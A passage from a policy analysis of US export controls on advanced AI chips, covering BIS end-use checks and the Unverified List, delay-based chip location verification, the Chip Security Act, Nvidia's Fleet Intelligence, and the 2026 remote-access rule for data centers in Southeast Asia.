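The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a rule that took effect with the memo, made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" an explicit ground for adding a company to the Entity List. Under the new text, a company may pose a significant risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". The rule deals separately with buyers who obstruct a check themselves, and requires a connection between their conduct and the failure of the check.

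### What happened in China

BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List that day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), ShanghaiTech University and Ningbo III Lasers. It did not identify which of them had gone unchecked because their government refused the check. Akin Gump pointed out that this left it unclear which organizations faced the second deadline, since BIS also puts buyers it cannot find on the list.

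The ministry's behavior changed quickly. In early December, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said it had been "more forthcoming", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Later that month BIS took 25 Chinese companies off its lists after successful checks. In mid-2023 Axelrod told a Senate committee that BIS had completed more than 90 checks in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). BIS removed 27 more Chinese companies that August and, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023), another four in December, for a total of 56 in the 14 months after the memo.

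The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) says the policy "led directly" to the visits. The timing supports that, because the first results came within ten weeks. But the years without visits overlapped with China's pandemic lockdowns, and The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reports that Axelrod himself dated the improvement from the end of the lockdowns. The policy and the end of the lockdowns probably both played a part. Axelrod's statement that China had not scheduled one check in over two years is also hard to reconcile with BIS clearing nine Chinese companies on the day of the memo, seven of which it had listed only that February. Either some visits had taken place or BIS had satisfied itself about the companies in another way.

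The figure of 90 is the number of completed visits, whatever the officers found. In December 2022, Estevez declined to discuss the results of any check. He also warned that Beijing's attitude had improved before, so success would depend on how long the change lasted.

The first companies to reach the Entity List because of blocked visits were Russian. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), nine of them moved there on December 16, 2022, ten days after their second period ran out. In the same announcement, BIS added YMTC for reasons it described as unrelated to any blocked check, and 21 organizations in the Chinese AI chip business because of their links to China's military and defense industry. Ningbo III Lasers stayed on the Unverified List for 14 months and came off after a check. Either the ministry had been blocking that check and BIS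 let its own deadline pass by about a year, or the listing had some other cause and the deadline never applied.

### How BIS has used the policy since

BIS put 13 more Chinese organizations on the Unverified List in December 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023). Diaz Trade Law describes the 60-day rule as still in force. But BIS has not always followed up on failed checks.

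The inspector general's audit covers 676 checks that BIS connected with Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Fiscal year 2022 ended a week before the memo, so 2023 is the better test of its effect. That year BIS put only 8 of 65 unverified cases, or 12%, on the Unverified List. Listing was not mandatory, but for 19 of the 94 unverified checks, specialists admitted that they should have nominated the buyer but had not. In one case, the officer recommended listing a buyer that had never answered BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. Nobody listed it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

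The Bureau of Industry and Security has also listed companies for their own obstruction. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), it accused an Indian company, AR Sales, and a Turkish one, Dentun Elektronik, of evasive conduct that prevented checks. It also accused both of diverting goods to Russia or trying to, so obstruction was not the only reason for listing them.

Trade policy has since weakened the second step, at least for China. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the United States had published no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. According to the account in The Straits Times, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), officials were holding back more than 100 listings to avoid tension with Beijing, including DeepSeek's, which the committee had already approved. One source said officials had also flagged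 dozens of companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, then left them off the list. A ministry that refuses a visit under these conditions has much less reason to expect an Entity List placement to follow.

Site visits matter again because Washington has resumed licensing some AI chips for China. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* summarized a New York Times investigation of the roughly two dozen companies approved to buy Nvidia's H200. Two of them, New Matrix and Maginfra, had empty offices at their addresses, and people working nearby had never heard of either company. An officer on a pre-license check would presumably have found the same thing.

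That month's rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also aims some consequences at countries instead of companies. The rule requires data centers to investigate their customers, and in it the Commerce Department promises to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The department will consider responses including import restrictions and new license requirements.

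### Does a blocked visit show anything about the buyer?

Counting a blocked inspection against the buyer can be a mistake. The argument for doing so is that an honest buyer wants the check, because passing it keeps the company off export restriction lists, so a buyer whose check did not happen is more likely to be diverting goods.

The first premise is mostly true, although an honest company may worry about its trade secrets or about annoying its own government. The problem is the unstated premise that the buyer could have made the visit happen, which is often false where a ministry decides whether to allow visits.

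Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one buyer in ten diverts goods. Left to themselves, 60% of the diverters and 5% of the honest buyers would avoid a visit. Suppose too that the government blocks a share *g* of all visits without caring who is honest. The probability that a buyer is diverting, given that no visit took place, is then

0.1 × [g + 0.6(1 − g)] ÷ {0.1 × [g + 0.6(1 − g)] + 0.9 × [g + 0.05(1 − g)]}

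| Share of visits the government blocks | Chance that an unvisited buyer is diverting |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Half | 14% |
| Nine in ten | 11% |
| All | 10% |

When a government blocks every inspection, as China did by Axelrod's account, a blocked inspection is no evidence about any particular company. A refusal is more informative when most inspections go ahead, so if the policy did get the ministry to cooperate, it also made the remaining refusals better evidence.

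The calculation assumes that the government is as likely to block inspections of honest buyers as of dishonest ones, which may be wrong. A ministry may know which factories supply the army and keep inspectors away from them. It may also protect an honest company that holds state secrets, or refuse a visit because of a dispute over tariffs. If refusals cluster among companies with other warning signs, such as purchases far larger than the business could use, that would suggest the ministry is shielding military suppliers. BIS would need good records to notice this pattern, but the inspector general found supporting documents missing from the central system for 111 of the 157 checks it reviewed.

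BIS can defend its policy without claiming that blocked buyers are probably guilty. A buyer who knows that no inspector can come has less to fear from reselling the goods. A visit after delivery can also help BIS discover a bad sale and stop the next one, so every sale is riskier without visits. Both arguments are sound, but they apply equally to every buyer in the country, including those BIS never asked to visit, so they support a license requirement for the whole country better than they support listing particular companies. BIS could answer that it asks to visit the riskiest buyers, but the audit found that specialists chose cases by different methods and that one did not know the agency's targeting guidelines.

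The better argument for listing individual companies is that it pressures their government. Estevez said the goal was "to drive better behavior from countries that were not allowing these checks". Honest companies suffer as a result, since the restrictions escalate whether the company or its government is at fault, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) notes. The pressure seems to have worked in China, which wanted the trade. It was less likely to work in Russia, where BIS was already refusing licenses for the goods it most wanted to control.

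### When nobody can arrange the visit

Under the 2022 rule, a host government's "action or inaction" can put a company at risk of listing. Read literally, that could cover a buyer in a country where the responsible ministry has closed or two rival ministries claim its role. Axelrod's exception for extenuating circumstances would probably apply, but it only extends a deadline, and a civil war can outlast several extensions. Listing the buyer would also create no pressure to cooperate, because there is no functioning government to respond.

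BIS then learns nothing about the buyer from the missing visit, but it might learn something from how the buyer responds. An honest company could offer shipping papers, dated photographs of serial numbers or an inspection by a firm that BIS trusts. BIS already accepts documents or other evidence in some cases where a buyer cannot show an officer the goods. Documents can be false, as the alleged leases in the Thai case show, so this is a weaker test than a visit. Still, BIS can fairly hold it against a buyer who offers nothing, because that is the buyer's own choice.

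### Refusing a sale without finding guilt

An export official does not need to believe that a buyer is guilty to refuse a sale. If *p* is the probability of diversion, refusing makes sense when

p × harm from diversion > (1 − p) × benefit of an honest sale

If there is a 10% chance that a buyer will divert AI chips to a military laboratory, refusing the sale is justified only if the harm from diversion is more than nine times the benefit of an honest sale. For a large order, an official might well think it is, since nobody can recall the chips once they are diverted, while an honest buyer can apply again next year. A prosecutor could not win a conviction on the same 10%. A blocked visit can justify the official's caution even if it doesn't change the probability, because the official can no longer check.

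The Unverified List separates buyers that BIS could not check from those it accuses of wrongdoing. BIS acknowledges that it may lack the information to put an unchecked buyer on the Entity List, and a completed check is normally enough to get the buyer off the Unverified List. On the Entity List, a company whose government turned inspectors away appears beside companies that BIS accuses of arming Russia, and banks and customers may not read the reason for the listing. Even if the government later allows the visit and it goes well, the company can come off the Entity List only if every department on the committee agrees.

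## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A government can bar inspectors from a data center, but the data center usually still needs a network connection because its customers rent the chips remotely. Delay-based location verification uses that connection, so officials in the host state don't have to schedule a visit. A server in a known location sends a message to a chip and times the reply, which sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The method works only if the manufacturer gives the chip a way to identify itself and the owner keeps it connected.

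### How the check works

The manufacturer stores a private key, which is a secret number, inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip without learning the secret. The check then has four steps:

1. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
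3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The random number stops the owner from recording a reply in advance. The signature stops the owner from putting an ordinary computer next to the landmark to reply in place of a chip that is somewhere else.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so

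maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

and each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, when they are really in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore. Even over a perfectly straight cable, a signal would take about 38 milliseconds to travel from a landmark in Singapore to Shanghai and back. A chip in Johor could reply in two or three. Any reply in under 20 milliseconds is fast enough to rule out China, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

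| Round trip to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be | What this means for a chip declared in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milliseconds | 300 km | It is in or near Johor |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | It is not in China, but it could be in Bangkok or Jakarta |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | It could be in Shanghai, or in Johor on a slow connection |
| No reply | No limit | It could be anywhere, including in a box |

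A careful regulator would leave some margin, because microwave links and hollow fiber carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second, so a reply from Shanghai needs only about 25 milliseconds. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* allows for cheaters using such fast links, but assumes that an honest owner's traffic takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometer, six times as long as light takes in fiber. With a deadline of 6 milliseconds, honest chips will then fail unless the landmark is within 100 km of them.

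### What a slow reply means

A signal cannot travel faster than light, but congestion, a detour through another country, slow signing or a deliberate pause can delay it. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, as long as the key is still inside it. A slow reply proves very little about the chip's location, and a missing reply proves even less.

Signal-delay checks suit export control because a smuggler wants a distant chip to look near, and adding delay only makes it look farther away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that an owner who slows the replies widens the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole globe, and that this may itself be a warning sign. A change in a chip's usual reply time can also be a warning sign. If a chip that has replied in 3 milliseconds for a year starts taking 45, someone may have moved it,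 or the data center may have changed its network provider.

Some invented numbers show how much a missing reply is worth. Suppose that a manufacturer exports 100,000 chips and smugglers divert 2% of them. In a given month, 90% of the diverted chips don't reply, and neither do 5% of the honest ones, because of repairs, storage or network faults. That leaves 1,800 diverted chips and 4,900 honest ones on the list of silent chips, so the chance that a silent chip is a diverted one is

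1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 4,900) ≈ 27%

A regulator who accused the owner of every silent chip would be wrong almost three times out of four. But an inspector who picked from the silent chips would find a diverted chip about 13 times as often as one who picked from all 100,000. Repeating the check narrows the list, because most chips that were not diverted come back online once repaired. The delay check is therefore much more useful for choosing where to send inspectors than for proving a violation.

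### Why not use GPS?

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares signal delay with two more familiar methods. GPS can locate a device to within about 3 to 100 meters, but its signals may not reach inside a data center, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Methods that use nearby cell towers or wifi routers are accurate to about 50 to 500 meters, but they rely on insecure infrastructure and typically require an antenna on the chip. Delay measurements locate a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, which is often enough to tell one country from another.

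Range figures like these come from systems that estimate a chip's position by comparing its reply times with typical network speeds. An unsigned paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and puts the median error of such estimates below 100 km. These estimates are more precise than limits based on the speed of light, but easier to cheat. IAPS worries about dark fiber, unused cable that someone can lease for private traffic. Its signals avoid the usual congestion and detours, so a distant chip can seem closer than it is. But they can't travel faster than light, so dark fiber doesn't defeat a check that uses only the maximum distance.

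For this reason IAPS separates locating a chip anywhere in the world, which it considers an unsolved problem, from showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. It thinks manufacturers should probably add the second, simpler check as soon as possible.

### The case for pings plus a few inspections

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of options for enforcing export controls. They compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and the delay check, which they call ping-based location verification. Tavenner reports that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently qualify. All the others fell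 short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each what the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is plausible because each inspection adds travel and labor costs, while one landmark can check thousands of chips a day. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

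The result is robust across the team's own assumptions, but its 10 million scenarios are not observations. Nobody has run a worldwide ping system against smugglers who know about it, so the share of diverted chips it would catch is still an assumption. The comparison also ranks methods by chips found per dollar, so a cheap method can rank first and still miss most of the smuggling.

Cost estimates for the landmarks differ. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. IAPS's own report estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $25,000 per server per year, that would pay for about 13 servers for three years, enough for a few landmarks around likely smuggling routes but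 not for worldwide coverage. Renting existing cloud servers could lower the cost, and a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's. Even $12.5 million is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027.

In the IAPS report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) also recommends delay checks first and inspections when something looks wrong. Unlike the CSET team, she would keep live video tours, directed by an auditor, as a cheaper step before a site visit, though she concedes that an owner could stage them or use AI to create the footage. The Thai case supports CSET's position, because people who allegedly moved serial-number labels onto dummy servers for a visiting officer could have fooled a camera more easily. Video may still help resolve honest faults, but it shouldn't be enough to clear a buyer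 already under suspicion.

Avellar also considers who should run the checks. BIS could run them, or exporters could, voluntarily or as a license condition. Independent auditors accredited by BIS could also do it, but no accreditation system exists yet. The 2024 IAPS report proposes adding a central registry of each chip's serial number, buyer and declared location. Without something like it, nobody would know which chips should reply, so missing replies would go unnoticed.

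Combining pings with inspections works less well where oversight is weak. If a country refuses visits, pings can still show that chips there have stopped responding, but inspectors can't get in to follow up. Officials can then hold the buyer's next order, as BIS does after a failed end-use check, but they may never learn where the chips went.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House followed within a week. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that version would have required security mechanisms in high-performance AI chips before export, and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. According to Legis1, a legislation tracker, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to implement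 the main requirements.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Accounts of the bill seem to conflict. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says it mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says it does not force companies to build in tracking technology or remote shutdown. That article adds that the bill accepts existing security practices and lets the commerce secretary waive some rules that would hurt American competitiveness. The likely explanation is that a company must verify where its chips are but can choose how. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports this reading by describing a definition that covers physical checks as well as software.

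The act would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, writes Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defense bill, though the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final package, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Congress had not yet passed that package.

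The law's usefulness could depend on the word "or." The CSET team found that inventory management tools are not secure enough, and a buyer who forges leases may well be willing to falsify an inventory. If the department accepts any inventory system, companies can comply without producing evidence that is reliable when the buyer is dishonest. The department could avoid this by writing rules that accept only methods meeting CSET's four criteria, as the team recommends.

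### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, before Congress had finished acting, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported a narrower rule requiring cloud companies in that region to enroll to become official Nvidia partners.

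Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An Nvidia spokesperson has said that tens of millions of the company's GPUs are in service in approved countries, so the software covers at most 1% of them.

The customer installs a program on its servers to read each chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which relays the technology site The Register, the system signs these readings with a certificate that Nvidia puts in the chip during manufacture, then sends them to an Nvidia verification server. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the program is open source and only reads data.

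Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but TecnoAndroid describes the cryptographic check of a chip's identity only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, which appear in several of the smuggling cases, are Hopper chips. Transformer reports that the H100 demonstration succeeded, so the hardware is not the obstacle.

It is less clear whether Fleet Intelligence performs the delay check described above. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that used the delay in communicating with its servers to estimate which country a chip was in, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. But Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. The reliability of the check depends on who does the timing. If Nvidia's server sends a fresh random number and times the reply, the delay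 limits how far away the chip can be. If software on the customer's machine measures the delay and reports it, a dishonest customer may be able to alter the measurement before the chip signs it.

Nvidia has also not said when the requirement takes effect or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed penalties for customers who fail to comply. Presumably its main leverage is that it can refuse to sell them more chips, which works better on a cloud company that expects to buy again than on a shell company that plans to disappear. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. Because the requirement covers cloud companies, a buyer that declares its servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did in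 the Thai case, might not have to install the tool.

### Where the check gives no answer

A developer can train a model on chips with no outside connection, and a military laboratory might do so anyway for secrecy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits for offline data centers. That is reasonable in a country that admits auditors, but elsewhere the owner can avoid the location check by disconnecting the chips.

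Chips in ships and warehouses are also offline, and smuggling typically happens in transit. The regulator can partly address this by setting a deadline, such as requiring every chip to reply from its declared location within 90 days of delivery. In the Thai case, this rule would have drawn attention to the servers that sat in boxes for months, and the dummy servers could not have signed a reply. A deadline doesn't prevent diversion, but it limits how many shipments the same buyer can receive before someone notices.

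Stolen keys are a more serious problem because they undermine the check's strongest evidence, the fast reply. A smuggler who extracts a chip's private key can put it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which will then sign replies for a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very difficult to remove. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction thousands of times to hide a large data center. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small differences in the hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, which can't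 show whether it would confuse two chips among 100,000.

The check is also least precise where oversight is weakest, because a landmark has to be near the chip and in a building that the regulator trusts. An uncooperative government could tamper with a landmark in a data center it controls. Suppose the nearest trusted landmark to Tripoli is in Malta, about 350 km away, and a chip replies in 15 milliseconds. The chip is then within 1,500 km of Malta, an area that includes Tripoli, Tunisia, Greece and most of Italy. This shows that the chip is not in China, but not that it is in Libya. Adding landmarks in Egypt and Tunisia would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

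Poor networks make this worse. According to the unsigned paper, where infrastructure is weak, traffic between two places in the same country may travel through another country first. A chip at its declared location then looks farther away than it is. For an export official, this error is safer than the reverse, because detours cause false alarms but cannot make a distant chip look near. However, a regulator who treated every slow reply as suspicious would mostly be penalizing poor countries for their weak networks.

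Chips already sold are hard to check for a different reason. The owner of an older chip may be able to add the check through a software update, but an owner who bought it from smugglers has no reason to install one. Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme are also hard to check. A US law covers American chips and Nvidia's software covers Nvidia's, but neither covers a data center full of processors from China's Huawei.

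Investigators sometimes find chips outside the scheme by other means. Lava, an Israeli security company, identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava found them through monitoring software that operators often leave reachable from outside, sometimes without a password. This identified the network, which a delay check would not do, but Lava could not establish where the chips physically were.

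### Security, privacy and sovereignty

Critics argue that location checks make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use mandatory location features to compromise the systems around the chips. The best reply is that a ping requires little new machinery, since the key is already in the chip and the landmark needs only a signature, not the ability to send commands. But any program that accepts outside messages can have flaws, and the monitoring software on the customer's server is a larger target than the signature. Publishing that software's code helps, because customers can inspect what they install.

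The objection becomes much stronger if the chip can also switch itself off. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working or loses some of its capabilities when it can't verify its location. This would solve the problem of missing replies, because a smuggler who disconnected a chip would lose the use of it. But a fault or a hacker could also shut down a data center that had followed the rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require kill switches or geographic locks. That makes the bill safer for buyers, but it means a missing reply is only a reason to investigate.

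Supporters say a ping reveals almost nothing private. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would not show what the customer is doing with the chip, or even exactly where the chip is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that chip companies already collect much more invasive data, such as power consumption and temperature. Both points are right about a bare ping, but Fleet Intelligence also collects power and temperature readings. Power readings over time can show when a company is using its chips heavily. A customer could reasonably object to giving Nvidia that information, and a system that recorded only the signature and the delay would avoid the problem.

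One objection concerns sovereignty, since a US company, under US law, would be monitoring equipment that someone else owns in another country. In 2025, China's internet regulator raised concerns about possible backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips have none. Industry groups warned Congress that tracking requirements could be burdensome, and critics described by Transformer fear that foreign buyers will turn to Huawei. Nvidia and others had also said that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible, but the feasibility objection is hard to sustain now that Nvidia itself has decided to require location software.

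IAPS replies that the check does not allow one-sided monitoring, because the chip's owner has to take part and uses it to support a claim about the chip's location. That is only partly right, since an owner who will lose access to new chips by refusing has limited freedom to refuse. But the realistic alternative, a license requirement for whole countries, may be worse for the owner. Rudometkin complained that the new US rules risk "vilifying an entire region". If honest companies could show that their chips were still in Johor, Washington would have less reason to treat all of Malaysia as a smuggling risk.

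A host state could still order its companies to remove the software or could block traffic to the landmarks. Chips across the country would then stop responding, so a failure to respond would not be evidence against any particular owner.

Even a fast reply doesn't show who is using the chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out. A chip in Singapore may be running ordinary services for an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. In either case, it would reply to the landmark in a few milliseconds.

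## Malaysia and Singapore: tracing who rents the computing power

A developer in Shanghai can train an AI model on rented chips in Johor, and checking the chips' location would not identify the developer. To find out who is using the chips, investigators need records from the companies that rent them out. In November 2026 the United States began demanding that information, mostly through the companies that supply the chips.

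### How remote access works

The customer signs a contract with a data center or a reseller, which opens an account and assigns servers to it. The customer's engineers log in remotely, upload their code and training data, and start a run that may last for weeks. At the end they download the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and nothing goes through customs. A file of 400 billion two-byte weights is 800 gigabytes and takes less than two hours to download at one gigabit per second.

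Until recently, renting seemed to be legal even for companies that could not buy the chips. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but the rule did not expressly cover rentals, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because companies there were building data centers to serve Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

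### The reported rentals

According to a Wall Street Journal investigation in November 2025, the Indonesian telecommunications company that bought 2,304 Blackwell chips had a Chinese customer for them, the Shanghai startup INF Tech. The startup used the chips remotely from China. They could lawfully be exported to Indonesia but not to China.

The newspaper had reported that June that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the training data for an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data center there. Carrying the drives avoided a slow and conspicuous upload, so a record of internet traffic would have missed most of the data.

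Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, is a more contested case. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. The US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls, and Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. A year later the US government reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch.

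The investigation of Megaspeed and some officials' wish to list it are not findings against the company. The reports also mix the suspicion that its chips were sent to China with the suspicion that Chinese companies were renting them. Nvidia could test the first by counting the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, but finding them all there would not settle the second. Even if Chinese companies did rent the chips, the rental may have been lawful at the time.

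### What the new rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. Sellers now need a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they have "knowledge" that it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group counts as Chinese.

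The requirement also covers indirect access. If a Singapore company rents chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company's use counts, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is roughly the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 16,000 TPP. The threshold in H100s is therefore

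12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

That is 94 servers of eight chips, which would need about one megawatt. The Indonesian deal would be far above the limit. Even if each of its 2,304 Blackwell chips counted only as an H100, they would total about 37 million TPP, three times the limit.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and says the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect in practice, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license. For training the largest models, though, 750 chips are few. At the speed assumed earlier for 10,000 H100s, a developer with 750 would need about 15 months to perform 10^25 operations:

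10^25 ÷ (750 × 10^15 × ⅓) = 4 × 10^7 seconds

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A customer that rents 700 H100s for two years gets over eight times as much computing as one that rents 2,000 for a month, but only the second exceeds the limit.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings, because BIS counts linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".

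Lawyers disagree about whose use to add up. WilmerHale counts all the access that restricted companies receive at a site, while Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold on WilmerHale's reading, but each would be well below it on Katten's.

The rule also covers some chips already abroad. If a data center starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license, even if the current owner wasn't involved in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case.

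### Five countries and one exception

The rule separately requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Suppliers using that exemption must send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

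The remote-access requirement exempts data centers that provide computing power only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. The exemption is hard to check because the same chips can rank videos and train a chatbot. A regulator would need records of what the customer ran, not just a contract or a count of chips. Katten also found that the rule contradicts itself, since its introduction requires operators serving recommender systems to have a license after 90 days.

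### Was it already illegal?

BIS maintains that some of these rentals were never allowed. In its view, the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China also applies when a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, meaning that it uses more than half of the total compute. The two tests can give different answers:

| Chips in the data center | Chips that a Chinese company rents | Over half of the compute? | Over the new threshold? |
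|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 500 | No | No |

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". In its May guidance, BIS (2026) had also told bona fide data-center operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using chips. BIS now encourages companies that broke the older restriction to report themselves. A company that believed its rentals were lawful may well hesitate, since reporting would give BIS its customer records and admit a violation that a court might not recognize.

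### Who has to ask about the customers

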